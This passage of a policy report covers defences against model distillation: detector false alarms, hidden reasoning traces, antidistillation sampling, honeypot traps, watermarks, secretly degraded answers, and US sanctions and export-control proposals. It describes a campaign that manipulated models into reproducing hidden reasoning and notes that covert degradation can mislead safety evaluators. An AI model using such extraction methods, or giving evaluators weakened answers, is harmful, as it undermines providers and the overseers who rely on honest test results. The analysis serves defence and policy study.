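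99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 honest customers for each distiller. Even if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.3%, as in the June study, and the detector caught all 100 distillers, it would still flag about 3,000 honest customers, and only about 3% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

The June detector also classifies windows of traffic rather than whole accounts, so heavy users run the risk of a false alarm many times. A business that sends 1.5 million queries a month fills 1,000 windows. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would trigger about three false alarms a month.

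A second check can greatly reduce the number of honest customers flagged. If the provider applied another equally accurate test to the 10,098 flagged accounts, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 98 distillers and 100 honest customers would remain, so about half of the accounts flagged twice would be distillers. In practice the errors would overlap, because an honest company that sends repetitive prompts all night will look unusual by several measures.

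The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many accounts the distillers run. Anthropic linked about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba alone. If 25,000 of the million accounts were distilling, the original detector would flag 24,750 of them and 9,750 honest customers, so 72% of its flags would be correct. The detector can therefore be useful during a large campaign even if it is nearly useless against a few careful distillers. Linking accounts to one another helps because a provider can then judge a whole network on its combined evidence.

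The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the detector's accuracy. A 1% chance that a flagged account is misusing the API may justify looking at its payment details, but not closing it.

### Giving away less

A provider that withholds information from all users doesn't have to identify which of them are distilling its model. Liu and colleagues' study of leaked training data lists the APIs for GPT-5 and Claude as returning no token probabilities. Researchers have used such probabilities to help calculate parts of other models, and access to them would also make distillation more efficient. A provider may need its partners to withhold them too, since the study lists Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models as returning probabilities for the five most likely tokens. That entry may cover models other than GPT-5.

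Honest customers also lose access to the probabilities. A developer who uses a model to sort insurance claims could use them to find doubtful cases for a person to review. Auditors could use them to check whether a provider had secretly changed a model.

Hiding the reasoning trace deprives people trying to copy the model of the best training material, but it also makes the model harder for legitimate users to check. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files, its owner may want to read the reasoning that led to the mistake, and a summary might leave out the important step.

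Hidden reasoning can still leak. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an operation to extract its models' reasoning that began no later than the first week of July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to make them reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Encryption protects a trace on its way to the customer and back, but the model has to work with the readable text.

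Providers have to look for attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and Anthropic has built tools that detect such attempts in API traffic. A mathematics teacher who asks for every step of a solution has a legitimate reason, but a crude filter could mistake the request for an extraction attempt.

### Answers that teach a student less

Instead of hiding its reasoning, a provider can change it so that a student model learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this as the teacher chooses each token. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. It estimates how much worse that model would become at a task if it trained on each possible next token. It then adjusts the teacher's choice:

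adjusted score = log p(token) + λ × estimated harm to the student

Here p is the teacher's original probability, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher can continue a proof with "so" (probability 0.6, estimated harm 0) or "hence" (probability 0.4, estimated harm 1). With λ = 0.5, the probability of "hence" rises from 0.4 to 0.52. The proof is just as good for a human reader, but over thousands of tokens, many such choices could make the text a poor training example.

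A strong effect requires a large λ, which makes the teacher choose tokens it would normally avoid. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures the resulting loss of accuracy. When the setting was high enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, to below its level before distillation. Ordinary random variation that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount barely affected the student, so the method works as intended. But few customers would pay for a frontier model that had become this much less accurate.

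*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that defences should be judged on whether the model's reasoning stays fluent and usable, as well as on accuracy, since a customer may need to follow the reasoning even when the final answer is right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit the damage by changing only a few influential parts of a reasoning trace. This also makes the changes harder to detect, both for a distiller and presumably for an honest customer.

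Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning after the teacher finishes it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that this reduced a student's accuracy on one test, MMLU-Pro, to around 10%. Its questions have up to ten options, so the student did little better than guessing. Changing only 30 individual tokens in each trace had much less effect.

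The October benchmark found far smaller effects. It tested antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and a third method, DOGe, against three ways of training a student. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to or took from the student's average accuracy:

| Defence | Student imitates answers to a fixed set of questions | Student imitates answers to generated questions | Student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own |
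|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered the student's score by more than about one point, and two raised it slightly. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a defence that worked in its inventors' tests will work against every distiller.

However, the benchmark used small models and very little data. In the defence tests, the teacher was an open Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and each student had 7 billion and trained on the answers to just 1,000 queries. In separate runs with Llama models, a student that directly imitated the teacher scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. If the extra answers taught the student so little, a defence had little learning to prevent. The results are even weaker evidence about campaigns with millions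 of exchanges and long reasoning traces.

### A trap made of useless facts

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a honeypot, a trap that looks valuable to an attacker, designed to waste a distiller's queries instead of spoiling the answers. It contains 1,500 linked topics for each subject area, all factually correct but of almost no use for modern work. One medical topic is the ancient theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease.

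The system gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, its wording and how long the user has been asking questions. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence to the answer that mentions one of the useless topics. An automated collector that bases its next question on the previous answer may then ask about that topic, and the reply will mention other useless topics.

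The researchers protected GPT-4.1, a commercial model, and trained a Llama student with 8 billion weights on its answers to 500 queries. They measured how often the student agreed with GPT-4.1 on five medical, financial and legal tests, and compared their trap with older defences:

| Defence | Student's average agreement with GPT-4.1 | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
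| Random changes to answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Watermark (DRW) | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Query detection (PRADA) | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| HoneypotNet | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Dai and Dong's trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

The trap reduced agreement by 6.2 points on average, while none of the other defences reduced it by as much as 2 points. Random changes to the answers increased agreement on one financial test from 28.4% to 33.7%, so altering answers can accidentally help a distiller.

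The trap also does relatively little harm to a customer it wrongly flags, who receives a correct answer followed by an odd remark about medical history. The researchers found no false alarms among 8,242 harmless test questions, but a real customer's long working session might look more suspicious. They also simulated heavy honest users, and 95% of those users' scores were at or below 0.57, just under the alarm threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 caused false alarms on 1.3% of the harmless questions.

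The trap works best on collectors that follow up on what they have just read. Its advantage in the medical tests shrank from 11.3 points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000, as the collector began to use up the useless topics. A defender would need a far larger trap against a campaign of several million queries.

### Marks that survive training

A provider usually can't see whether someone has trained a model on its answers. Watermarks could provide that evidence. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a text. In a common design, a secret key selects a share γ of the vocabulary before each token, and the provider makes the selected tokens slightly more likely. To check a text of T tokens for the mark, the provider counts the selected tokens, g, and calculates how far the number is above chance:

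z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 selected ones. If it contains 80, z is 4.9, which would happen by chance only a few times in a million.

A student model trained on watermarked answers might learn the same slight preference and show it in its own output. The provider could then buy access to the student, or download it, and test it for the preference. The provider wouldn't need to identify the distiller beforehand, so the base-rate problem would not arise when the queries are made. But it would have to watermark every customer's answers, and in Dai and Dong's comparison, the watermark reduced accuracy for ordinary users more than any other defence did.

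In the October benchmark, the marks mostly did not survive training. Liu and colleagues tested three marking methods on three kinds of student model, training each kind once on marked answers and once on unmarked ones. With ADFP, they found no trace of the mark in two of the marked students and no meaningful evidence of it in the third. With GINSEW, the clearest difference between marked and unmarked students appeared in only one of the three kinds.

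The third method, Radioactivity, had a more serious problem, because it could find strong evidence of a mark even when a student had trained only on unmarked answers. It reports a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if there were no mark. For one kind of student, the p-value was about 2.5 in 100 million after training on marked answers and almost exactly the same after training on unmarked ones. For another kind, the evidence was stronger without the mark (0.03) than with it (0.18). A provider that relied on this test could accuse a company that had never trained on its marked answers.

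The benchmark also tested DuFFin, a method that needs no mark and instead measures how often a suspect model's answers to a set of diagnostic questions match the teacher's. The three distilled students matched the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four comparison models scored between 28% and 71%. A distilled student scored higher than a comparison model in only 2 of 12 pairings, which is worse than chance. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the highest-scoring model was a smaller model from the same Qwen family as the teacher. Even so, a court would need much stronger evidence than these methods produced.

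All of these student models had 7 billion weights and trained on 1,000 answers. A mark might be easier to detect after training on millions of answers, but a developer could dilute it by mixing the answers with a large amount of its own data.

### Anthropic's results against real campaigns

The most encouraging figure comes from a provider, Anthropic, whose *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. This would be a much larger effect than any in the October benchmark, and it fits the anonymous claim that better defences helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

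Anthropic's range is wide, however. If the reduction applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic reported for three companies together in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million. A provider also can't count collection it doesn't detect, so the true reduction could be smaller if some distillers have found methods that are harder to detect.

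### Secretly altering answers for suspected distillers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the collected answers less valuable. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies mean this for requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious, and that they don't want the provider to tell the user. SecureWorld lists three kinds of change: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style.

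Providers have good reason to secretly degrade a suspected distiller's responses rather than ban its account. The agencies say that Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, so a ban may delay the distiller by only minutes. If its data slowly gets worse instead, it may waste weeks of training before it finds the cause. It would also have to spend more on checking the data it collects, which the agencies say some companies already do. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would keep a working account, which is better than losing it overnight.

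The harm to a legitimate customer who receives altered answers depends on the kind of change. A different but correct proof does little harm. Shallower reasoning could leave a programmer with code containing a fault the full model would have found, and the programmer would pay the normal price and never learn why. A suspended customer at least knows to appeal or find another provider.

The harm to honest customers also depends on how certain the provider must be before it alters answers. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a provider that altered answers after a single flag would give worse service to about 100 honest customers for each distiller. "High confidence" should require far more evidence than a single flag, but customers can't check what it means in practice. SecureWorld notes that honest heavy users may now reasonably wonder whether their answers have been secretly downgraded.

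Outside evaluators are especially likely to look like distillers. They send large numbers of difficult questions in a fixed format, concentrate on subjects such as programming and mathematics, ask for explanations, and repeat the whole set whenever a new model comes out. If a provider secretly gave them weaker answers, the scores they report would understate the model's abilities.

Evaluators might not notice when a defence alters a model's answers. Suppose a model would normally solve 60 of 100 problems, and altered answers reduce this to 55. The standard error is about 5 points, so the drop would look like chance. A larger test would measure the lower score more precisely but wouldn't show that it was wrong. When Fable 5 passed test questions to a weaker model, evaluators at least knew about it and could report how often it happened.

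An artificially low score is most dangerous when the test is about safety. If a provider has weakened its answers to a government institute's account, the institute might wrongly conclude that the model can't help with an attack on a power grid. An intelligence service testing a rival country's models through a front company could make the same mistake. A researcher measuring refusals might count a deliberately vague answer as a safeguard that worked.

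According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory says providers should inform safety researchers and third-party evaluators of changes instead of silently degrading the answers they get. But a provider can do this only if it knows who these users are, and SecureWorld warns that automated rules could easily confuse a benchmarking project with a distillation campaign.

Registered access would be the simplest solution. Testers would prove their identity and describe their work, and the provider would exempt their accounts from altered answers. This would suit established institutes, but it would be less useful to a researcher who tests safeguards without permission, or to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is in a country that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve. A dishonest provider could also use the registrations to give testers a better model than other users get.

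Telling evaluators about altered answers after the test would avoid that problem. The provider would keep a record of every answer it altered. An evaluator could test through an ordinary account, identify itself afterwards, and ask whether any of its answers had been altered. It could then discard those answers or repeat the test. An independent body might have to confirm the evaluator's identity and inspect the record, since a distiller would also like to know which of its answers were altered.

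Providers could also limit secret changes to those that leave the final answer correct. A programmer would still get working code, and an evaluator who marks only final answers would still get an accurate score. This would protect the model less, because a distiller could still train on the answers. Evaluators who also grade the reasoning would need to know about the changes.

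## Government responses: information sharing, sanctions and export controls

A provider sees only the queries that reach its own servers, and it can do little about foreign distillers beyond closing their accounts. Governments can warn other providers and penalise the companies responsible. The United States has so far mostly issued warnings. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have sanctioned any company for distillation, and Congress appears not to have passed any of the bills on the subject.

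### The White House memo

American policy dates from 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios signed the memo known as NSTM-4. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memo's main commitments:

- to tell American AI companies who is trying to distil their models and how
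- to help the companies coordinate their defences
- to develop best practices with industry
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable

The memo imposes no penalties, although PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) presented it as a crackdown. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI fulfilled much of the first three commitments by naming companies, describing their methods and recommending defences. The government has done less about accountability.

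*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, criticises the memo for not saying which legal powers the government would use and for ignoring the chips that distillers need to train their models. But it welcomes the memo's recognition that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open-weight models.

### What competitors may tell one another

A distiller banned by Anthropic could move to OpenAI the same day with the same payment card, and OpenAI could react much faster if Anthropic told it about the card. CNAS suggests that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text, but the hashes won't match if even one word differs.

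The obvious place for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Start-ups and SpaceXAI are not members, although the September advisory named SpaceXAI's Grok among the distilled models. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

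American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits, but treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. According to Just Security, sharing details of fraudulent accounts would probably pass the weighing test. An agreement to release new models only to trusted customers for the first few months would be riskier, because it could look like a cartel restricting output. Such an agreement might also be more effective, because without one, a distiller that can't reach one company's newest model can use a competitor's. The legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

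Congress solved a similar problem with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*), but a temporary spending bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

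Even a long renewal might not help much against distillation, because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. Stealing API keys or attacking hidden reasoning traces would fit the definition better than paying for access and training a competing model on ordinary answers.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026, would create an exemption specifically for AI. It would let companies exchange information about several security risks, including distillation that seriously threatens national security and is carried out by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they own, control or direct. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they told the Justice Department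 first. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.

The bill's protection for sharing information doesn't cover boycotts. Companies could tell one another about a suspicious customer, but an agreement to refuse service to that customer might still be illegal. Without this limit, a business that one provider wrongly flagged could lose access to every frontier model.

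Agreements to delay a release carry a greater risk of abuse. The largest developers could use a real security concern to slow a competitor or protect sales of their existing models. The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department of these agreements but would keep the notices from the public. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their good faith, or if the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall.

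Google supports the bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). Just Security's article also argues for it, but its authors had advised the bill's sponsors. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

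### Customers' privacy

An antitrust exemption would not remove the limits that privacy law places on sharing. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies may voluntarily disclose about the messages they carry, store or process for the public. Congress wrote it with e-mail and remote computing in mind, and it isn't settled whether it covers AI providers. If it does, the rules are roughly these:

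| Information | Disclosure to another company | Disclosure to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Account records, such as names and IP addresses | Generally allowed | Only under an exception |

The most useful exceptions cover disclosures that the customer has agreed to and those necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A provider that reported a campaign against its own model would have a good argument under the second exception. Its argument would be weaker if it gave prompts to a competitor purely to help protect the competitor's model.

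The 2015 cybersecurity act overrides such restrictions for information it covers, which is another reason it matters whether distillation counts as a cyber threat. The prompts may also contain other people's secrets. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, those customers had no reason to expect that Anthropic would receive them, let alone share them with OpenAI or the FBI.

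### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The most detailed proposal for sanctions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, with an amendment putting the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department, according to IAPS. In June Huizenga proposed adding the bill's text to a larger package, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

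The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It violates terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

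A competitor that queries the API in its own name, without deceiving the provider, would therefore meet the third condition if the provider's terms forbade training on the answers. Officials could infer its purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, their focus on particular skills, and its use of coordinated accounts. A public institute that sends thousands of programming questions might show some of these signs, but testing a model meets the definition only if the tester also uses the results to build or improve another model.

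The Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which had supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could freeze the companies' American property and ban dealings with them, but would not have to.

These penalties could also reach companies in allied countries. The bill applies to any "entity of concern", which includes companies in China and Russia and any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack. A French start-up that trained a chatbot on GPT's answers, in breach of OpenAI's terms, could therefore appear on the list, but an American one could not because the bill covers only foreigners.

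The bill's most severe penalties would be for violating the sanctions, for instance by paying a company whose property the President had frozen. These penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. The bill would not make distillation itself a crime.

The bill also requires a committee of officials to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main export blacklist. Read literally, the requirement covers only attacks after the department finishes its first assessment. The vote must happen within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, only attacks in the following 30 days would count. The campaigns already reported would not trigger a vote, though the department could list the companies behind them under its existing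 powers.

Just Security considers the assessment one of the bill's strengths because a systematic investigation could show how much each company relies on distillation, which the existing evidence does not. It also argues that optional sanctions give the President something to bargain with, because a company could avoid them by ceasing to distill.

The bill has no standard of proof, no hearing, and no procedure for getting off the list. It also bars the government from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission, so an accused company might never see the evidence. The September advisory's lists of models contained errors, and similar mistakes on a sanctions list could do much more damage.

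### The other bills

Senator Bill Hagerty's office announced the BLADE Act, the Senate's closest counterpart to the House bill, on 5 August in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Hagerty introduced it with Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and the Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. The bill would direct the government to identify and publicly name the companies behind model extraction attacks, and would authorise Commerce Department export controls and Treasury Department financial sanctions against them. Its aim is much the same as the House bill's, so many of the same concerns about proof and mistakes apply.

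In October Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which contains no sanctions. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers depend on.

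Such a definition would be useful because Hansen, for example, describes distillation as something a company does with false accounts, which leaves out its ordinary uses. The bill's weakness is that large providers already have defences and federal advice about them. Voluntary guidance would probably help smaller providers more but would do little to discourage the distillers.

Supporters of these bills often argue that stopping distillation would gain time. Whitesides told Johnson that each month of delay for China is another month to build safeguards. Harrigan fears that China can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost and then overtake the United States when American investment falters. Meserole has testified that distillation helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

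These figures don't show how much time a sanctions law would gain. Chinese companies have also improved their own methods and published their results for one another to use. If distillation accounts for only a small part of their progress, stopping it completely would restore only a small part of the lead.

### Sanctions the government could already impose

The government doesn't need a new law to act against some distillers. It has three main powers:

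| Power | Effect on a company | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone sending it American goods, software or technology that the export rules cover needs a licence | It poses a risk to US national security or foreign policy |
| IEEPA | The government can freeze its American property and ban dealings with it | The President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | The President must impose at least five penalties from a list, unless he grants a waiver | It knowingly took part in or benefited from major trade secret theft that threatens the United States |

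Z.AI and SenseTime are already on the Entity List, but not for distillation. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Z.AI has since released several strong models, so listing a company doesn't stop it from developing AI.

An interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The stated concern was DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence services, as Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. Blacklisting DeepSeek would therefore not have been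 a penalty for distillation.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is much more powerful. Since 2015, a presidential order under the Act has authorised sanctions against foreigners who use cyber operations to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The government could try to apply this order to extracting hidden reasoning traces, but a model's ordinary answers are not secret. The President could also issue a new order aimed at distillation.

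Freezing a Chinese developer's property would also affect Americans who use its models. Just Security warns that sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. A company that downloaded the weights before the sanctions might be able to keep using them, but it could hesitate to pay the developer for support or accept an update.

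IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", an exception Congress wrote to protect the exchange of ideas across borders. In 2020 federal courts relied partly on this exception to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that the exception also covers published weights, research papers and model outputs. The argument is plausible for papers, less certain for weights, and weakest for paid services such as cloud hosting.

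The 2022 intellectual property law is the hardest of the three to apply because it covers only trade secret theft. IAPS proposes to solve this by amending H.R. 8283 so that the government would automatically treat companies that carry out model extraction attacks as participants in activity connected with significant trade secret theft. A competitor that collected only ordinary answers could then face penalties for theft, even though the provider had sold those answers to the public.

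This proposal comes closest to what Sokhansanj fears, a property right for AI companies in text they didn't write. H.R. 8283 is narrower, because it gives providers no new right to sue and does not target American companies. But it would let a provider's contract determine whom the government can punish. If OpenAI banned customers from training any model on its models' answers, even a small one for sorting e-mail, a foreign customer that broke the ban could be committing a model extraction attack under the bill.

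The bill could also deter research. A German university could train a small model on Claude's answers to study how traits pass from one model to another. If Anthropic's terms prohibited this, the university could meet the bill's definition, which excludes only conduct that the provider permits. Officials would probably not sanction the university, but its lawyers might still stop the experiment, and other researchers might avoid American models. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting good-faith research or by requiring both deception and a threat to national security.

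### Whether an answer is an export

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology. Exporting usually means sending one of these out of the country, but giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts. The government has to decide how these rules apply when a model in Virginia answers a question from someone in Beijing.

The traditional view is that a provider does not export a model by offering access to it through an API. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that a company that only lets customers use its computing power is not exporting, because it doesn't send them controlled goods, software or technology. An AI provider likewise keeps its software and weights on its own servers. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the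 most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The content of an answer can still be subject to export controls. If a model gave a foreign customer unpublished technical details of a missile guidance system, the law could treat the answer like an engineer's e-mail containing the same details. The Law Reform Institute's tests showed that a model could realistically give such an answer. But a distiller that asks for solutions to mathematics problems or fixes for ordinary software will rarely receive controlled information.

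The government could argue that millions of harmless answers together transfer something valuable enough to control. This argument is weak under the present rules, which control particular technologies rather than the general ability a student model may gain from many examples. The Commerce Department could write a rule on access to frontier models, but it would have to specify which models and customers the rule covers.

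The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not settle whether an answer from Claude is an export. The order was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act. According to Just Security, the act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department's rules also restrict some services that Americans provide in support of such weapons, even if they export nothing. If the order relied on those rules, the government would not have had to claim that Claude's answers are exports.

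The order's ban on foreigners inside the United States fits better with the idea that giving them access was an export, but the government never published its reasoning. Just Security objects that such private, one-off orders leave companies and the public unable to tell what the threat is or which models might be next.

Export controls on API access would also be an awkward defence against distillation. A licence requirement would not reveal who was behind a false account. But export law can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules, so a provider deceived by a distiller might be fined. Providers would probably respond by demanding more documents from honest foreign customers, or by refusing to serve them.

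### Chips for training the student

A US Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips in other countries. Data centres need a licence for their advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

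The department did not have to declare remote use of a chip an export, because it could attach a condition to the chip itself, which had left or would leave the United States. It can't do this for a model that runs on servers in Virginia, because nothing physical has crossed the border.

The rule can slow a distiller that needs those chips to train its student model. How much depends on the stage of training. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

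C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training the same model on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's answers, roughly the amount that R1's smaller students received, would take about 8.9 × 10²⁰. The pre-training takes 3,700 times as much computing.

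The rule therefore does little to prevent a company that already has a base model from imitating a teacher model's answers. It can do much more to limit pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, which helps explain why Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models. It may also make distillation more attractive, since a company with fewer chips has more reason to save compute by learning from someone else's model.

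The restrictions may already be affecting business outside China. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Reuters says the measures threaten the low costs that have helped Chinese developers compete. If those costs rise, customers who rely on cheap Chinese open-weight models, including American start-ups, could also be harmed.

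### China's options and America's allies

China has rejected the accusations, and it can retaliate if the United States imposes sanctions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in making or carrying out measures against China, and refuse them visas. Chinese companies can also sue people and organisations that comply with such measures. A bank or cloud company that does business in both countries might therefore risk penalties in China if it obeys American sanctions.

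China can also put pressure on the wider economy. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced much stricter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. H.R. 8283 also covers companies at least half owned by a distiller, so it could revive part of that dispute. The decision not to list DeepSeek suggests the administration takes the risk of escalation seriously.

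The United States has tried to involve other governments. On 24 April, the day after Kratsios signed the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal message to Beijing. H.R. 8283 would require a strategy for working with allies. Just Security considers this necessary because many of the resellers and false-account suppliers operate outside China.

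No allied government appears to have imposed sanctions for distillation or passed a law aimed at it. Britain has contributed mainly by testing models, including Kimi K3. The Business Times reports that Malaysia, which is not a treaty ally but hosts many data centres, planned to warn them about companies on American blacklists. Such warnings could support the chip controls, but they would not stop anyone from querying Claude through a false account.

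Allies may also hesitate because American measures can affect their own citizens and companies. The June order cut off researchers in London and Tokyo as well as Beijing, and H.R. 8283 would let the US government sanction a European company over an American provider's terms of service. A narrower law that applied only to deceptive campaigns would be easier for other governments to support and would not affect most researchers and open-model developers.
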